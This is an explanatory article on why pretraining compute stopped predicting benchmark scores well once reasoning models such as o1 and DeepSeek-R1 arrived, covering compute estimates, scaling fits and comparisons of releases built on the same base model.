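# How reasoning training and longer inference weakened pretraining compute as a predictor of benchmark scores

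## Training compute, benchmark scores and how reasoning models are made

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its developer first pretrains it on a very large body of text, using an algorithm that adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine what it computes) so that it gets better at predicting the next token. Pretraining compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. Until 2024, it predicted fairly well how a language model would score on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions and tasks that researchers use to compare models.

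In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a reasoning model. After pretraining, reasoning models are trained further, mostly by reinforcement learning, and learn to write a long chain of thought before they answer. They score far higher in mathematics, programming and science than earlier models with similar pretraining, so pretraining compute has become a weaker predictor of scores. How much weaker depends on how much compute now goes into the later training and into each answer, and on how much that compute raises scores.

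### Counting the operations

Researchers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. For a model with N parameters that trains on D tokens, the usual estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives the factor of 6. The forward pass, which runs the network on one token, takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 operations. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how the prediction error would change with each parameter and with each intermediate value in the network. Each of those two calculations takes as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4 per parameter. Inference needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2 × N operations for every token the model reads or writes.

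Many recent models are mixtures of experts. Such a network contains many parallel blocks, the experts, and a routing component sends each token through only a few of them. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to a research group's database of AI models, therefore counts only the active experts. DeepSeek-V3, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, can serve as the worked example. It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) puts its pretraining data at 14.8 trillion tokens. The estimate is then

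6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Using all 671 billion parameters would give a figure 18 times too large. At inference, the same model needs about 74 billion operations per token. A 500-token answer takes about 3.7 × 10¹³ FLOP, and a 20,000-token answer takes forty times as much. Even the longer answer uses a tiny amount of compute compared with the training run, but inference compute is needed again for every question. The rule underestimates the compute for very long answers because it leaves out the attention mechanism, which relates each token to all earlier ones. In a large model with internal vectors about 8,000 numbers long, attention takes as much compute as everything else at around 64,000 tokens.

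Many developers keep the formula's inputs secret. In those cases, Epoch AI estimates compute by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and a typical utilisation of 30 to 50%. If those hardware details are also unavailable, it infers compute from the model's benchmark scores. It warns against using these score-based estimates to study how scores depend on compute, because the reasoning would be circular. The uncertainty can be large. For GPT-4, OpenAI's main model of 2023, Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90% interval from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵. It gives no figure for GPT-4o, the 2024 successor.

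### The benchmarks

A benchmark score is usually the share of tasks that a model gets right. These are the benchmarks that come up most often in the research on compute and reasoning:

- GPQA Diamond has 198 very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with doctorates get 65% right and skilled non-experts with web access 34%, by the figures in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. Guessing yields 25%.
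- MATH Level 5 consists of the 1,324 hardest test problems in a collection from American school competitions, as Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5* describes it.
- AIME is a 15-problem exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States. Every answer is a number.
- OTIS Mock AIME is a set of practice exams in the same style, harder than MATH Level 5.
- FrontierMath goes up to research-level mathematics. Our World in Data describes 300 problems in three tiers and 50 exceptionally difficult ones in a fourth, many of which could take a specialist hours or days. Epoch AI built it with funding from OpenAI, and at its launch the leading models solved less than 2%.
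- Humanity's Last Exam is a broad set of expert-level academic questions, which the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) presented in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.
- SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix real problems that users have reported in software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub.
- Terminal-Bench consists of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer's terminal.

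Scores for the same model can differ between evaluators. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for its Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, while Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs and attributed the difference to evaluation settings such as the prompt. Ten points is a large difference when estimating how compute affects scores, so comparisons are safest within one evaluator's results. Some models' training data may also have included the questions or close variants of them, which Epoch AI considers a particular concern for MATH Level 5.

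### Why the axis is logarithmic and the curve S-shaped

Training compute is best plotted on a logarithmic axis because it varies so widely that most models would crowd together at the left edge of a linear one. In Epoch AI's data, Meta's Llama 2-70B, released in 2023, took 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train and scored 25% on GPQA Diamond. Llama 3.1-405B, released the following year, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 47 times as much, and scored 51%. More importantly, a logarithmic axis suits the way returns to compute diminish, since equal multiples of compute bring roughly equal gains in score. Epoch AI found that, above 10²⁴ FLOP, each tenfold increase in training compute went with about 12 more percentage points on GPQA Diamond and about 17 on MATH Level 5, though the MATH results were much noisier.

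A straight line cannot hold for long, since scores have a floor and a ceiling. Below 10²⁴ FLOP most models in the same data hardly beat guessing on GPQA Diamond, and a few fall below it because they fail to give their answer in the required format. At the other end there are few questions left to gain. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now answers 96.3% of GPQA Diamond correctly in Artificial Analysis' tests, and no amount of extra compute could add more than 4 points to that. The usual choice is therefore an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

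score = g + (c − g) / (1 + e^(−k(log₁₀ C − m)))

Here C is compute, g is the score from guessing, c is the ceiling, m is the point on the logarithmic axis where the curve is halfway between g and c, and k is the curve's steepness. The curve is nearly straight around m, so a phrase like "12 points per tenfold" makes sense there. It flattens near either end, where very different amounts of compute correspond to almost the same score.

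Individual models scatter widely around such a curve. DeepSeek-V2 took about 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and scored 42% on GPQA Diamond, while DBRX, by the American company Databricks, took 2.6 times as much and scored 30%. Newer models tend to beat older ones of equal compute because developers find better data, architectures and training methods. DeepSeek-V3's base model used less than a tenth of the training compute of Llama 3.1-405B's base model but did better in mathematics and code, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. The relationship between compute and scores was tightest within one developer's family of models, where most other influences on scores stayed the same.

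### One scale from many benchmarks

Any single benchmark is informative only along the steep part of its curve, and models now pass through that part within a year or two. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by joining many benchmarks into one scale, 41 of them according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) set out the approach, which resembles the statistics that testing bodies use to compare students who sat different exams. In the current version, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, every model has a capability and every benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and

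expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope governs how fast the score changes around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, for example, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. A computer fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once to the table of known scores. If enough models have been tested on both an easy benchmark and a hard one, the fit can place the two benchmarks on the same scale, along with models that have been tested on only one of them.

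The index's units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The fit uses no data on compute or release dates, so a researcher can plot the index against either without circularity. The index has only one dimension, which is a weakness here. As Epoch AI acknowledges, a highly specialised model may get a low value despite being very capable in its own field, and a training method that helps mathematics much more than writing will show up as a moderate overall gain.

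### How developers make a reasoning model

Developers start with a pretrained network, or base model, which can continue a text but is not yet very useful as an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on curated pairs of inputs and good outputs. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model writes its own answers, each answer gets a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In earlier chatbots, the reward typically came from a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer.

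To make reasoning models, developers added reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the procedure in detail. The company started from the DeepSeek-V3 base model and trained a first version, R1-Zero, without supervised fine-tuning. In each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A mathematical answer earned a reward of 1 if its final result matched the reference and 0 otherwise. For code, a compiler and a set of tests determined the reward. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format, but none for the quality of the reasoning.

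The algorithm then compares the 16 answers by subtracting the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are right, and ignoring the format reward, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the right answers and lowers it for those in the wrong ones, within limits on how much a single step can change the model. If all 16 answers are wrong, they provide no signal for the update. The method therefore depends on a base model that already succeeds some of the time, and DeepSeek gives part of the credit to V3's pretraining data, which contained a lot of mathematics and code and so helped the model produce plausible solutions.

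Over 10,400 such steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, although DeepSeek did not reward length, and began to include checks of earlier reasoning and new attempts using a different method. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and average length jumped. Because training and answer length increased together, it is hard to tell from this run alone how much each contributed to the gain in accuracy.

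R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples, then applied reinforcement learning. It followed this with another round of fine-tuning, which included writing and other general tasks, and a second round of reinforcement learning. The finished model writes out its chain of thought before the answer, and each token of that chain takes the usual 2 × N operations.

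DeepSeek's set of training tasks contained 26,000 mathematics questions, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, and further problems in programming and logic. The mathematics and science questions are similar in kind to those in GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5 and AIME. DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs because their correctness is difficult to determine. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks tend to consist of closed, easily checked tasks, on which reasoning models do best, so gains on benchmarks may overstate gains elsewhere.

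### From GPT-4o to o1

OpenAI has published much less about o1. Its *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) states that large-scale reinforcement learning taught the model to use its chain of thought, and reports that accuracy on AIME rose steadily both with more of this training and with more time spent on each answer. Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (Nov 2024)* lists 48% on GPQA Diamond and 50% on MATH Level 5 for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. Epoch AI's *o1* lists 77% and 95% for o1, whose full version came out a month later. In OpenAI's own tests, which used an earlier GPT-4o, scores rose similarly on GPQA Diamond, from 50.6% to 77.3%, and more steeply on the 2024 AIME, from 9.3% to 74.4%. On the ECI, in Epoch AI's data of September 2026, GPT-4o scores 129.4 and o1 scores 142.7, and their 90% intervals do not overlap.

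GPT-4o is probably o1's predecessor, and Epoch AI thinks o1 most likely took less than 20% more training compute. At the slopes given above, 20% more compute should add about 1 point on either benchmark. Scores actually rose by 29 points on GPQA Diamond and 45 on MATH Level 5. OpenAI has not confirmed that GPT-4o is o1's predecessor or how much compute o1 took, but even doubling training compute would add only about 4 points on GPQA Diamond and 5 on MATH Level 5. The prompt cannot explain the gap either, since Epoch AI asks every model, including GPT-4o, to work through these questions step by step.

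The answers, however, became much longer. Epoch AI's token counts for a similar pair of Anthropic models indicate the scale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had some reasoning training, wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and turning on its "extended thinking" mode multiplied its output by another 10 to 20. Inference compute grows at least in proportion to the number of tokens.

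Models now differ in pretraining compute, reinforcement learning compute and inference compute. Before o1, reinforcement learning was a small part of training and most models answered at moderate length, so a chart of benchmark scores against pretraining compute omitted little variation in the other two. On such a chart for GPQA Diamond, o1 would sit almost directly above GPT-4o, 29 points higher.

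## What earlier fits to training compute predicted and where they missed

Researchers had been fitting curves of benchmark scores against training compute for years before o1 scored far above them. How much o1's scores count against those curves depends on what the researchers wanted to predict and whether scores were already drifting from the curves before o1.

### Two fits from 2024

In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen pooled public models from different developers, fitted curves directly to training compute, and extrapolated the models' benchmark scores. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto noted in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) that pooling is difficult because developers get different amounts of capability from the same compute.

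Their own approach was to predict scores from other scores. They collected results on standard benchmarks for 77 base models from 21 families, a family being one developer's models of different sizes. Scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together, so a few weighted averages can stand in for the whole table. Three such averages captured about 97% of the variation, and one alone captured nearly 80%. Within a family, this general capability rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

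capability = family's level + family's slope × log C

The fit was close, with an R² (the share of variation it explains) above 0.9. But each model family had its own level and slope, so the same amount of compute predicted different performance in different families.

Ruan and colleagues tested the method by fitting it to 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, the compute used for Llama 2-7B, and predicting the scores of 30 larger ones. They chose tasks on which models stay near chance for a long time and then improve quickly. Predictions from the capability averages were accurate, while those from training compute had much larger errors. They published their fitted curves in May 2024, and the predictions held up when they checked them four months later against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1-405B. That check covered models collected up to 1 September, before OpenAI released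 o1-preview, the early version of o1, on 12 September.

With this method, a reasoning model's high scores on some benchmarks would raise its estimated capability and so its predicted scores on others. But someone who knows only the next model's compute budget cannot use the method without first assuming the level and slope of the relation between compute and capability in a model family.

Ruan and colleagues studied two ways of spending more inference compute on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They fitted separate curves for direct answers, answers after a chain of thought, and answers that combined five sampled chains of thought. They could predict from the weaker models' results how much the stronger ones would gain. The benefit of using a chain of thought also grew more with capability than the benefit of combining several. But the study used base models with no special training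 in reasoning, and gave them only modestly more inference compute. It left fine-tuning and heavier use of inference compute to future work.

### Wrong slope, shifted level and omitted variable

A fit to compute can go wrong in several ways, which are easier to see in a formula. On the steep part of the S-curve, a score is roughly

score = a + b × log₁₀ C + d × z

Here a is the level, b is the slope, and d is the effect of z, which is anything else that affects the score, such as the amount of reasoning training or the length of the answer. A fit to compute alone omits z.

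- The slope is wrong if compute raises scores faster or more slowly than the fitted b.
- The level has shifted if a is higher for new models than for those in the fit, because developers now get more out of the same compute.
- A variable is missing if z has changed and the fit has no term for it.

These errors can look alike. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute adds 8 points to a benchmark score, and developers who used ten times as much compute also did better post-training, which added another 4. A fit to compute alone will then give a slope of 12 points per tenfold increase, and it will overpredict the score of a developer who scales up pretraining and changes nothing else. If z instead jumps for every new model at once, the fit will show a shift in level. Such a shift is often the combined effect of unmeasured variables.

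The step from GPT-4o to o1 is a useful test because one of these explanations drops out. If o1 took 20% more training compute, Epoch AI's line for GPQA Diamond, at 12 points per tenfold, predicts a gain of

12 × log₁₀(1.2) = 12 × 0.079 ≈ 1 point

For 20% more compute to produce the actual 29-point gain, the slope would have to be about 366 points per tenfold increase in compute, on a benchmark with a maximum score of 100. No plausible correction would make the slope that steep, so the cause must be an upward shift of the whole line or a variable missing from the fit.

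Two early results suggest that benchmark scores depend on something besides training compute. In Epoch AI's tests, o1-preview scored 70% on GPQA Diamond and o1-mini scored 61%, but on MATH Level 5 o1-preview scored 68% and o1-mini 81%. If scores depended only on training compute and rose with it, the same model would have scored higher on both benchmarks. This reasoning holds even though Epoch AI had no compute estimates for either model.

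### The slope was uncertain before o1

The 12-point slope is less reliable than it looks. Epoch AI's table of results contains 14 models with a GPQA Diamond score and an estimated training compute of at least 10²⁴ FLOP, all released by July 2024. A least-squares line through these models rises by only about 4 points for each tenfold increase in compute, with a standard error of about 3, and compute accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in their scores. GPT-4 used about 20 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V2 but scored 9 points lower.

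Differences in data and training can easily hide the effect of compute among these 14 models, which come from many developers and span a factor of less than 40 in compute. The effect is clearer within a single release. Llama 3.1-405B took 4.8 times as much compute as Llama 3.1-70B and scored 51% against 45%, or about 9 points per tenfold increase in compute. But a typical model among the 14 lay about 6 points from the fitted line, so a forecast for a single new model needed a wide margin of error, though much less than 29 points.

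Scores on some benchmarks do not follow a simple curve. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported predictable improvement. Only 18, or 39%, closely followed a straight line after a standard transformation. On the other 28, as models improved at predicting text, scores fell, rose and then fell, showed no trend, were very noisy, or stayed flat and then jumped.

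That analysis uses pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, as its horizontal axis instead of compute. Researchers often prefer loss because models with the same loss tend to get similar scores even if they differ in size and amount of data. Predicting scores from compute adds a step, from compute to loss, so there is no reason to expect it to do better. But 39% is a harsh count for this comparison. Lourie and colleagues classed tasks with a sudden jump as irregular because a jump is hard to extrapolate from small models, yet an S-curve can describe such a task well once there are models on both sides of the jump.

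They also found that the pattern for a given task depends on the setup. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores went up and down in one collection of models but followed a clean trend in another, where the researchers had formatted the task differently and used other model architectures. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, a trend was visible only in the collection that covered a wider range of losses. These findings about the shape and slope of the curve for pretrained models are a reason to distrust a fit on any single benchmark, but they don't explain why o1 scored so much higher than GPT-4o.

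### The level was already rising

Three models in Epoch AI's data have estimated training compute between 7.8 and 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On MATH Level 5, Llama 3-70B scored 22% in April 2024, Llama 3.1-70B scored 39% in July, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B scored 58% in September. None is a reasoning model like o1. The sampling settings were identical for Llama 3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B and slightly different for Llama 3.1-70B. At nearly the same compute, the score rose 36 points in five months, not far short of the 45-point gap between GPT-4o and o1.

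Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) offer an explanation for such shifts in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They define training on the test task as using knowledge of the benchmark's type of task during training, for example by adding question-and-answer material to the pretraining data. This differs from leaking the test questions, and they regard it as legitimate or at least unavoidable.

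"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" evaluated 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Its regression accounts for pretraining compute and whether a model dates from after November 2023, when developers began to report training on data relevant to benchmark tasks. At equal pretraining compute, newer models scored an estimated 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

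They then fine-tuned every model for three passes on the same examples, about 100,000 for multiple-choice questions and 600,000 for mathematics. Older models gained much more from this than newer ones, which narrowed the gap between them to about half a point on both benchmarks, no longer statistically significant. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of pretraining, three passes through the 200 million tokens of mathematics add only 0.03% to training compute.

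Changing the question format gave a similar result. Evaluators usually score the ARC and HellaSwag benchmarks by checking which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Scored this way, newer models had no significant advantage. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead listed the options and asked the model to choose a letter, newer models led by 11 to 12 points. On MMLU, they switched from letter choices to scoring by probability, and the advantage nearly vanished. Newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but did not necessarily know more. Memorising test questions would not produce this pattern, because the questions were the same in both formats.

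The same experiment also shows how well compute can predict scores when models are equally prepared for the test. Among the older models, a straight-line fit of MMLU scores to the logarithm of compute had an R² of 0.63. After each model had trained on 64,000 examples of the task, the R² was 0.95, so much of the original scatter around the line came from differences in preparation.

Reasoning training partly fits this description. DeepSeek's training questions for R1 resembled the benchmarks, so older models may have been able to gain some of R1's advantage from the same practice. The experiment cannot show how much, because its models received ordinary fine-tuning without reinforcement learning, and it did not vary how long they could reason before answering.

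### An upper boundary instead of an average

If post-training differs so much between models, a curve through the middle of the data doesn't describe any particular model. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead asked how high a score developers can reach from a given amount of pretraining compute with the post-training methods current at the time. They used about 5,000 existing results for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and evaluated more than 2,000 further models. Many of these are different fine-tuned versions of the same few dozen base models, so it is possible to see how post-training affects scores when pretraining compute is fixed.

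The fitted S-curve has 98% of models below it and 2% above. The fitting procedure penalises an error 49 times as heavily when a model is one point above the curve as when it is one point below, so the curve moves up until only a few models remain above it. Using only the best model at each level of compute would be unreliable because its score may be an outlier. For instance, one version of Llama 3.2-1B scored 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next best version of the same base model scored 8%.

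To test whether the boundary lasts, Zhang and colleagues divided the existing results into four periods from mid-2022 to March 2025. They fitted the curve to each period and counted how many models from the next period lay above it. The table gives the boundary they estimated at 10²⁴ FLOP from all periods together, and how well it held over time.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP | Change over time |
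|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 82.8% | Some |
| BBH | A mixture of difficult tasks | 70.0% | Little |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge in many subjects | 56.3% | Little |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 53.9% | Most |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | 53.5% | Little |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | Little |

On the four benchmarks with little change, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. This is less strict than it sounds, because only 2% of models should be above the boundary, and 2 points more would double that share. The count also ignores how far above the boundary those models are. Across all six benchmarks, the average error was 2.2 points for the S-curve and 3.6 points for a flat line that ignores compute, so a forecaster could do fairly well on this test without knowing how compute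 affects scores. A second measure, which includes distances from the boundary, favours the S-curve by about 20%.

The clearest miss in mathematics came from the earliest comparison, in which Zhang and colleagues fitted the boundary to models released up to June 2024 and tested it on models released from July to September. DeepSeek had not yet released R1, so open-weight reasoning models of that type cannot have caused the miss. As with the three models of equal compute, mathematics scores were rising for other reasons before reasoning training spread.

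The additional models, released between April 2024 and March 2026, include newer families such as Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. On most benchmarks, the best results still fell below the old boundaries. MATH Level 5 was again the main exception. Its boundary rose mostly for models with a lot of pretraining compute and hardly at all for those with little, so its slope changed as well as its level. This suggests that newer post-training methods work best on heavily pretrained models, although the developers of the largest models may also have put more effort into post-training.

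A separate fit to the number of parameters need not contradict this, because training compute also depends on the number of training tokens. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the estimated boundary on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% at the start of the period covered to 94% at the end, while the boundary on MMLU-Pro rose from 15% to 52%. But training a model of that size takes 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP on 2 trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP on 15 trillion, so the training compute of small models can grow too. The fit gives firmer evidence that small models have nearly caught up with larger ones in competition mathematics but still clearly trail them on broad knowledge.

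The boundary for GPQA hardly moved, although o1 gained 29 points on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the same questions. The two results concern different populations of models. Most entries in the open-weight data are variants of small base models, with several hundred built on Llama 3-8B alone, and the periods used in the stability test end only two months after R1's release. A few reasoning models could score far above a 98% boundary without moving it. Zhang and colleagues also put all models through one evaluation pipeline, which makes scores comparable but does not show what a larger token budget would add. In a smaller set of leading models, many of them closed, they found that scores on GPQA Diamond still rose with pretraining compute, while scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock AIME showed no such pattern.

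### How far the defence of the fits goes

The earlier curves can be defended as conditional predictions of what more pretraining would do with the post-training and inference methods of their time, so a later change in those methods should not count against them. Zhang and colleagues state this condition for their own boundary. They say a new type of training recipe could raise it at fixed compute, and that too many new models above the line would indicate such a change. But they wrote this in 2026, after o1. Ruan and colleagues' caveat about fine-tuning and heavier inference may also owe something to hindsight, since their revision list dates the discussion of limitations to 25 September 2024, about two weeks after o1-preview.

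Older work supports the defence better. Jones (2021) and Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) described how additional inference compute can make up for less training compute, and Davidson and colleagues (2023) described large gains from improvements made after pretraining. A forecaster in early 2024 could therefore have known that scores might rise well above the curve without much more pretraining. Knowing this falls short of forecasting o1, because a forecaster cannot tell from a general account of such gains when a developer will achieve them or how large they will be on a particular benchmark.

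The defence works for the slope, since nothing about o1 contradicts the claim that ten times as much pretraining would have added around 12 points to the GPQA Diamond score of a model like GPT-4o. It is much weaker for forecasts of the best score a given amount of compute would produce a year later. Those forecasts assume that the curve's level stays fixed, and in mathematics the level had been rising fast for months. A careful analyst could have seen this in the data available by the summer of 2024, without anticipating reasoning models.

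### What a fair backtest requires

A backtest applies a forecasting method to past data and compares its predictions with what happened next. A backtest here would have to use the data, curve type and choice of benchmarks as they stood before 12 September 2024. Ruan and colleagues came closest by publishing their curves in advance, but their check ended too early to include a reasoning model.

The test needs models whose training compute is known. This rules out o1, which Epoch AI left off its chart for lack of an estimate. Models with published training details, such as DeepSeek's, are therefore more useful than their rankings suggest. The test should also include later models without reasoning training, because otherwise the analyst would credit reasoning training with progress that was happening anyway. If the curve underestimates those models by 15 points and reasoning models by 40, only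 the 25-point difference could be due to reasoning.

Evaluation conditions matter just as much. The same evaluator should run all the models with the same prompt and tools, and report how many tokens each one used. Where a model allows it, a second run with a small token budget would help show how much of the miss comes from longer answers. The benchmarks should also be hard enough that the best models can still improve their scores.

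Finally, the forecast needs a margin of error, because scores typically scatter 6 points around the GPQA Diamond line and a 5-point miss on one model means very little. On one of the measures in *Prescriptive Scaling*, a flat line did almost as well as the S-curve, so a compute-based forecast should also have to beat simple alternatives, such as the latest best score or an extrapolation by release date, before its success or failure counts as evidence about compute.

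## Successive releases built on the same pretrained model

Developers often pretrain one network and then release several models from it, changing only the post-training. These models have the same pretraining compute, so it cannot explain why a later one scores higher than an earlier one. In the formula score = a + b × log₁₀ C + d × z, subtracting the earlier score from the later one cancels the compute term and leaves the effects of post-training, inference and evaluation.

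The comparison works even when C is secret, as it is for o1, as long as there is good evidence that the two models share a base and therefore the same C.

### How to establish a shared base

The best evidence that two releases share a pretrained model is the developer's statement of which training stages it repeated. In its change log, *更新日志* (2026), DeepSeek states that V4-Flash-0731 has the same structure and size as its preview version and that the company redid only the post-training. This detail is easily lost in news coverage. TechNode reported in English that DeepSeek had retrained the model, which could equally mean that it had started from scratch.

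If a developer hasn't said whether two releases share a pretrained model, outsiders can compare their architectures. A different size or layer design usually rules out a shared base, but a matching design doesn't prove one, since a developer can train the same design twice on different data. If the weights of both models are public, outsiders can also compare the parameters directly. Two training runs with different random starting points produce unrelated parameters, while post-training usually leaves most parameters close to their earlier values. But continued pretraining also starts from the existing parameters, so a close match can't rule out a modest amount of it.

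Model names and version numbers are a poor guide to whether two releases share a pretrained model. DeepSeek (2026) announced DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with a new architecture and new pretraining methods, though its name suggests a small revision of V4-Flash. According to the DeepSeek model card, the company trained it from scratch on 45 trillion tokens. GPT-4o and o1 probably share a base despite their unrelated names.

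For closed models, outsiders have to rely on what insiders tell them or on indirect signs such as price, speed and knowledge cutoff. The table grades the main cases by these standards.

| Releases | Evidence for a shared base | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | Developer's detailed account of the training | Strong |
| V4-Flash preview and V4-Flash-0731 | Developer's statement, same architecture | Strong |
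| V4-Pro preview and V4-Pro-0813 | Same architecture and size | Moderate |
| V4.1-Flash of September and October 2026 | Same architecture and configuration | Moderate |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct and Thinking | Same size and family | Moderate |
| Cursor's Composer 1 and 1.5 | Developer's statement, closed weights | Moderate |
| DeepSeek-V3 and V3.2 | Same lineage, but with added pretraining | Partial |
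| GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-5 | Outside reports | Weak |

### DeepSeek-V3, R1 and V3.2

R1 is the best-documented early case because DeepSeek described how it trained the model from V3's base. The sharpest before-and-after comparison comes from R1-Zero, whose accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during a single reinforcement learning run. The released V3 and R1 differ less because V3 had already been through ordinary post-training. Epoch AI puts V3 at 133.1 and R1 at 139.7 on the ECI, with 90% intervals that do not overlap. DeepSeek reports GPQA scores of 59.1% for V3 and 71.5% for R1.

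In March 2025, two months after R1, DeepSeek released an updated V3, called V3-0324. DeepSeek reported that the update raised V3's scores from 39.6% to 59.4% on AIME, from 59.1% to 68.4% on GPQA and from 39.2% to 49.2% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. V3-0324 scored 137.1 on the ECI. DeepSeek offered it as an ordinary chat model and R1 as its reasoning model, yet the update closed three quarters of the gap between the original V3 and R1 on GPQA and more than half of the gap on the ECI. Sorting models into "reasoning" and "non-reasoning" therefore hides some of the changes made in post-training.

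DeepSeek also updated R1 in May 2025. Its score rose from 70.0% to 87.5% on the 2025 AIME and from 71.5% to 81.0% on GPQA. DeepSeek noted that the new version used more tokens on difficult problems, so these gains reflect both better training and longer answers. The ECI rose by only 2 points, to 142.0, and the intervals for the two versions overlap.

V3.2, released in December 2025, reached an ECI score of 146.5, following earlier scores of 133 and 140. The step to V3.2 is a less direct comparison than the step to R1 because V3's base was pretrained further along the way. When DeepSeek announced V3.1 in August 2025, it said that it had continued pretraining the base on about 840 billion more tokens, about 6% of the original 14.8 trillion, so that the model could handle longer texts. V3.2 then introduced a sparser attention mechanism, which required further training of the network.

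The added compute is too small to explain a 13-point gain at the usual rates. Meta's Llama models indicate what those rates are, since each family contains models of different sizes with similar training. From Llama 2-7B to Llama 2-70B, the ECI rose by about 15 points per tenfold increase in training compute, and from Llama 3.1-70B to Llama 3.1-405B by about 5. Even if all the extra pretraining came to a fifth of the original amount, it should have added only

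15 × log₁₀(1.2) ≈ 1.2 points

at the steeper rate. This assumes that the added tokens were about as useful as the earlier ones. Developers tend to choose the data for late stages of pretraining with particular care, so the true contribution could be larger, but it would have to be about ten times larger to account for the whole gain.

In July 2025, Alibaba released separate Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active. Epoch AI lists the Instruct version at 139.0 and the Thinking version at 144.8, again with intervals that do not overlap. Because both versions came out in the same month, general progress between release dates cannot explain the difference.

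### A retrained V4-Flash overtakes a larger model

DeepSeek released previews of two new models in April 2026. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives their pretraining details. V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and trained on 32 trillion tokens. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, their pretraining took

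V4-Flash: 6 × 13 billion × 32 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

V4-Pro: 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

V4-Flash therefore had about a quarter of V4-Pro's pretraining compute, and only about three quarters of that of V3, which was released in December 2024. The estimate leaves out attention compute, but both V4 models use the same compressed attention design, so the ratio between them should be roughly right.

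DeepSeek replaced the Flash preview with V4-Flash-0731 on 31 July and the Pro preview with V4-Pro-0813 on 13 August. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026), a page for developers who want to run the model, lists scores for all four releases. Most of the benchmarks test agents, models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a terminal or a browser.

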